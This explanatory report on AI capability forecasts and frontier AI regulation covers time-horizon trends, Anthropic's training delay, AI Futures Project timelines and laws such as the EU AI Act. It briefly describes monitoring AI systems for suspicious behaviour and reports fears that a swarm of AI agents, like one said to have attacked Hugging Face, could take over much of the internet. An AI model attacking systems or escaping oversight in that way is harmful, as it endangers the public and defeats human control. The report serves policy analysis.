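In its November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy already contained a plan for this situation. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had also planned for security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The policy also calls for alignment assessments that examine models' internal workings and test them under pressure.

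On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced further steps. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

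Anthropic slowed down even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay and will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to end the delay.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. If Anthropic produced a new generation every six months, 14 days would add at most 8% to the cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add between a third and a half. The real slowdown would be smaller either way, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

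## How much warning the trend gives lawmakers

Legislation takes much longer than a company's 14-day wait. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. OpenAI's o1 came out four months after the Act became law, with a time horizon of about 40 minutes. By the end of that two-year period, the best model on METR's chart had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Lawmakers who want rules in force before a dangerous ability appears therefore have to rely partly on forecasts, many of which start from the time-horizon trend.

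### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is:

months = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

Press reports in November 2026 put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 4.2 times as long, or 2.06 doublings away. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the same reports, a model would reach a working month in 7.4 months, around July 2027. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper, it would take 14.4 months, until about February 2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) calculates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, which gives just under nine months.

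| True horizon in November 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 11.0 | 21.4 |
| 40 hours | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| 80 hours | 3.8 | 7.4 |

A twofold error in the current value moves the date by one doubling time.

It's less clear what a model with a one-month horizon could do. In METR's note on the limits of its method, Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do that person's whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could distinguish these two possibilities.

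Company records give much later dates. The curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks puts the 50% point at 2.2 hours in October, with a doubling time of five months. At that rate, agents would succeed at half of the month-long tasks that researchers give them in about 31 months, in spring 2029. Reaching 80% success would take almost 15 years, since the fitted value there was 16 minutes and the doubling time 19 months. That last figure is too uncertain to plan around, because it comes from two sets of success rates seven months apart. But the choice between METR's tests and OpenAI's records changes the date more than a twofold error in either one would. The earlier dates are probably more relevant to cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks, and the later ones may be more relevant to the replacement of researchers.

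### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's 2025 trend implied that models would reach a one-month horizon in about 2030, which already looks too late. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every seven months from there gives 6 hours 40 minutes in November 2026. The reported horizon is 40 hours, six times as long. The old trend would have reached 40 hours around May 2028, so models are about 18 months ahead of it. Changes to METR's tasks may account for part of this lead, and 40 hours is at the upper end of the estimates.

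In a note nine months after the paper, Kwa still stood by the 2030 date. He also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in those nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. He may have been right not to abandon a six-year trend over a few models, but giving the recent models more weight would have produced a better forecast for 2026.

Others expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, and no model on METR's chart passed eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Greenblatt estimated that growth had still sped up, with the horizon doubling every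 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time showed no slowdown by November 2026, although the prediction runs through 2027. The post also estimated that a horizon of about six months would probably be enough for AI companies to double the speed of their research and development. METR found roughly that acceleration at Anthropic when the best reported horizons were about a week, or 25 times shorter, so someone who had predicted the horizon perfectly could still have missed the acceleration.

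Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have been wrong in both directions. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then its own development within about two years. A later check, discussed at Second Thoughts, found that AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point. Yet by November 2026, the project's forecasters calculated from METR's study that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

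One wrong input can ruin an otherwise careful model, as two older forecasts show. According to a review quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models came close on spending and the price of computing power. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual improvement makes algorithms about four times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition system.

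### Why the trend could slow down or speed up

Money is the clearest reason to expect a slowdown. Each year, companies have tripled or quadrupled the computing power they use for training. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If companies couldn't raise that much, they would depend more on better algorithms and chips.

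Reinforcement learning may run into limits sooner. A company that raises the share of its training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much of it without buying more chips, but it can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. Training on longer tasks may also take more compute, because an agent has to work for longer before it receives a reward.

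One commenter on the post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which had risen quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then returned to their older, slower rate. Another suggested that noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons. Both wrote in early 2026, so they may have been describing a pause that later models ended. Their comments also fit OpenAI's records, in which task length grew much more slowly at 80% success than at 50%.

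Faster AI research could have the opposite effect. A model that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length. If such a model is possible, horizons must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. Kwa considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for this, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It describes how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Kwa notes that changing this one parameter can move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. The project's model measures difficulty in terms of computing power and algorithmic progress, but a version in months shows why the parameter matters so much. If the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes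 *g* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take:

months = d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

When *g* is exactly 1, this becomes *d* × *n*, the steady growth of the earlier calculation. Starting from 40 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months gives:

| Horizon, in working time | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
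| One year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 100 years | 26 months | 44 months | 80 months |

In the first column, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, because the doublings shorten so quickly that all of them together take no longer than that. In the last column, the horizon would take almost seven years to reach a century. But the dates on which the three columns reach a one-month horizon differ by less than a month. We can't distinguish these curves with existing data, so a forecast for the next year deserves much more trust than a forecast of when AI will be able to replace all programmers.

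### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In January 2026, The Independent (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*) reported that the group had used a new model to push its forecast for autonomous coding into the 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made the dates earlier, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast trend and Opus 4.6 had impressed the forecasters.

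| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding | 2027 the most likely year |
| December 2025 | AI automates coding | 2030s |
| April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
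| November 2026 | The same | probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The last two rows concern a harder milestone than the others, so the forecasts moved forward even more than the dates suggest.

By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as a basis for its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling the gain twice makes them three times as fast. This measure is closer to what the group wants to predict, but much harder to observe from outside a company.

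The November forecast was mainly a response to METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the study to mean that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI that can replace all human researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

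The forecast date varied with the method. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty was treated. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The full model gave the earliest date, February 2027, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

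The agreement among these results is less impressive than it seems. Most of the methods rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in the evidence from one company could affect them all at once. The February date also comes from a small, unusual set of futures in a model that had just made a bad prediction. The forecasters say that they published quickly, may have made mistakes, and have reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

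Even people who share concerns about advanced AI disagree about when it will arrive. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and wants plans that would work whether or not it arrives then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away. Naam objects that what companies report about real work is very hard to reconcile with influential forecasts, which imply that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years.

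For lawmakers, the size of changes to a forecast matters as much as its latest date. A specialist group moved its forecast by several years between December 2025 and November 2026. That period is shorter than the time New York's AI law took to come into force after the governor signed it.

### What the laws require

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the systemic risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies. It can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations as a systemic risk, and may consider benchmark results when doing so. Coding tests could therefore inform a designation, but the Act sets no score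 that triggers these duties.

A code of practice that companies can use to show compliance comes closest to using a forecast. It calls for them to define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now. It also lists automating AI research among the abilities to consider.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers, defined by their revenue and the computing power they use for training, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with laws in California and Illinois as transparency measures. The Illinois law will add audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but those may be the wrong tests.

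In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore an alarming coding result without breaking any law.

None of these arrangements imposes a duty when AI reaches a specific coding score or time horizon. Coding evidence can still matter indirectly when a law makes companies publish their own thresholds. If a company says it will tighten security once AI doubles its rate of progress, regulators can ask whether that has happened. But the company chooses the threshold and can usually change it. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions.

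Lawmakers have good reason to use computing power and money as triggers, because a company knows both before it finishes training a model and neither depends on how a tester counts cheating. But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall as algorithms improve. Anthropic has therefore proposed reviewing such thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with thresholds based on ability.

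The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also set its thresholds in money. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary, says that companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire independent, government-licensed organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Large developers below those thresholds would face annual audits of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The commentary warns that too few organisations might qualify as assessors, so a slow assessor could delay a company as effectively as a ban. The bill's sponsors anticipated part of this problem and would have a government watchdog review the number and independence of assessors every year.

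### What can change before 2028

Illinois can begin to require audits in January 2028, 13 months after December 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about twelvefold in that time, from 40 hours to about 490, or three working months. If they double every seven months, they would grow 3.6-fold, to about 145 hours. In either case, the first auditors may have to assess models that can do much longer tasks than lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the requirement.

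If a law takes a year to pass and another year to come into force, lawmakers who want it in place when models reach a one-month horizon have to start two years earlier. On the fast trend, the horizon grows about 100-fold in two years, so they would have had to start when it was about 1.6 hours, which the best models passed in 2025. On the slow trend, they would have had to start when it was about 15 hours, which models passed in the first half of 2026. A legislature that begins now is therefore late for this target on both trends, unless it moves unusually fast or progress slows.

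Lawmakers often act after an ability has been demonstrated. LawAI describes how Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, came to support a frontier AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. She wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. A demonstration is more convincing than a trend, but it leaves no time to prepare for the ability demonstrated.

### Acting on the trend early

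In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) argued against waiting for a thorough understanding of AI's risks, partly because its limitations can disappear quickly. One of his examples is a test of whether computers can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In 2016, the best entrants in a prize competition barely beat chance. By 2019, AI had reached the 90% accuracy the prize required, although researchers suspected it relied on tricks.

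In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make models safer. His November essay proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent tests, and delay the use of new models to build their successors. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed an ability threshold without matching safeguards.

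Lifland and colleagues would go further, preferring an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks AI can be built safely, wants its benefits and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

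If the trend slows on its own, a restriction on training could delay useful products for little gain in safety. It could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford compliance costs that would keep new ones out. Revenue thresholds partly address this objection by exempting small companies, but a growing company would still face the costs once it became a serious competitor.

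A slowdown can also be hard to enforce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so total use hardly changed. The restriction was meant to secure one model, so this shift doesn't mean it failed, but a law intended to slow progress would have to cover what companies do with the computers they free up.

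### Reporting and embedded evaluators

OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Public tracking would give lawmakers much better evidence than a coding benchmark, and it would be far less burdensome than a pause if progress turned out to be slow. Useful reports would come out every few months, use the same definitions each time, and include unreleased models, since METR's study found more acceleration when it counted them.

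*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticised OpenAI's wider policy proposal for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about methods of measurement, thresholds or who would do the assessing. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since suggested one possible measure, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity is roughly how poorly a newly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It takes little compute to calculate and isn't limited by the length of the longest task in a test suite, but it reveals little about dangerous abilities and misses improvements from later training.

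Companies could also choose measures that flatter them, so Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. He compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator who is present every week could notice an acceleration before it appeared in a published benchmark, and could check whether a promised delay had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run the company says it postponed.

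Mother Jones notes that the companies still decide how much access evaluators get, which makes the evaluators far less independent than bank examiners. Zvi thinks evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative says Anthropic has also hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would give Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing access and having a public body choose the evaluators, with the companies paying through a levy.

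### Preparing without a forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should not depend on predicting when AI will reach a given ability. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's effects depend on how organisations adopt it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can limit and recover from harm whichever forecast is right. Measures for this include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

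Malo and colleagues found some evidence of slow adoption in the software market. Purchased software's share of American investment kept growing even as agents' abilities rose sharply. But 32% of respondents in one survey said their organisation had avoided at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Organisations may therefore start to change their behaviour well before the change is visible in national statistics.

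Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is weakest where adoption is fast and harm is hard to reverse. AI companies use their own agents as soon as they can, so slow adoption in hospitals or banks would not slow AI research. Recovery is also a poor plan for an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control. But resilience has a large advantage over the other proposals because it doesn't depend on timing. Better backups help a hospital and more technical staff help a government whether models reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or 2030. Reporting is compatible with this approach, and Narayanan and Kapoor support more transparency. The main disagreement is over binding limits on training, which supporters want before the evidence is conclusive and which Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasts are too uncertain to justify.
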